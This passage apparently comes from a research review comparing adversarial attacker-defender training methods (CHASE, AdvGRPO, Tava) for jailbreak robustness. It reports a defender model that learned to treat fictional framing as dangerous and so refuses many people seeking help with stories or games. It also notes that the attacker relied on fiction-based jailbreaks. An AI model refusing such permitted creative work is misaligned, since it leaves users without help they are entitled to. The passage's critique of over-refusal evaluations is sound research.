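Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that the attacker came to rely on fictional framings, so the defender learned to treat fiction as a sign of danger. They present this as acceptable because many real jailbreaks also use fiction. But the defender now refuses many people who only want help with a story or a game.

The choice of harmless training data probably contributed. AdvGRPO rewarded helpful answers to harmless WildJailbreak prompts throughout the defender's reinforcement learning, and lost at most two points on XSTest. CHASE left harmless prompts out of that stage and later added only ordinary instructions, which gave the defender little practice at telling harmless fiction from an attack. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

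Tava's check for over-refusal also used Alpaca instructions, but only 56 of them, so the largest rise, 3.6 points, amounts to two prompts. The check provides little evidence of how those defenders would respond to figurative or fictional requests.
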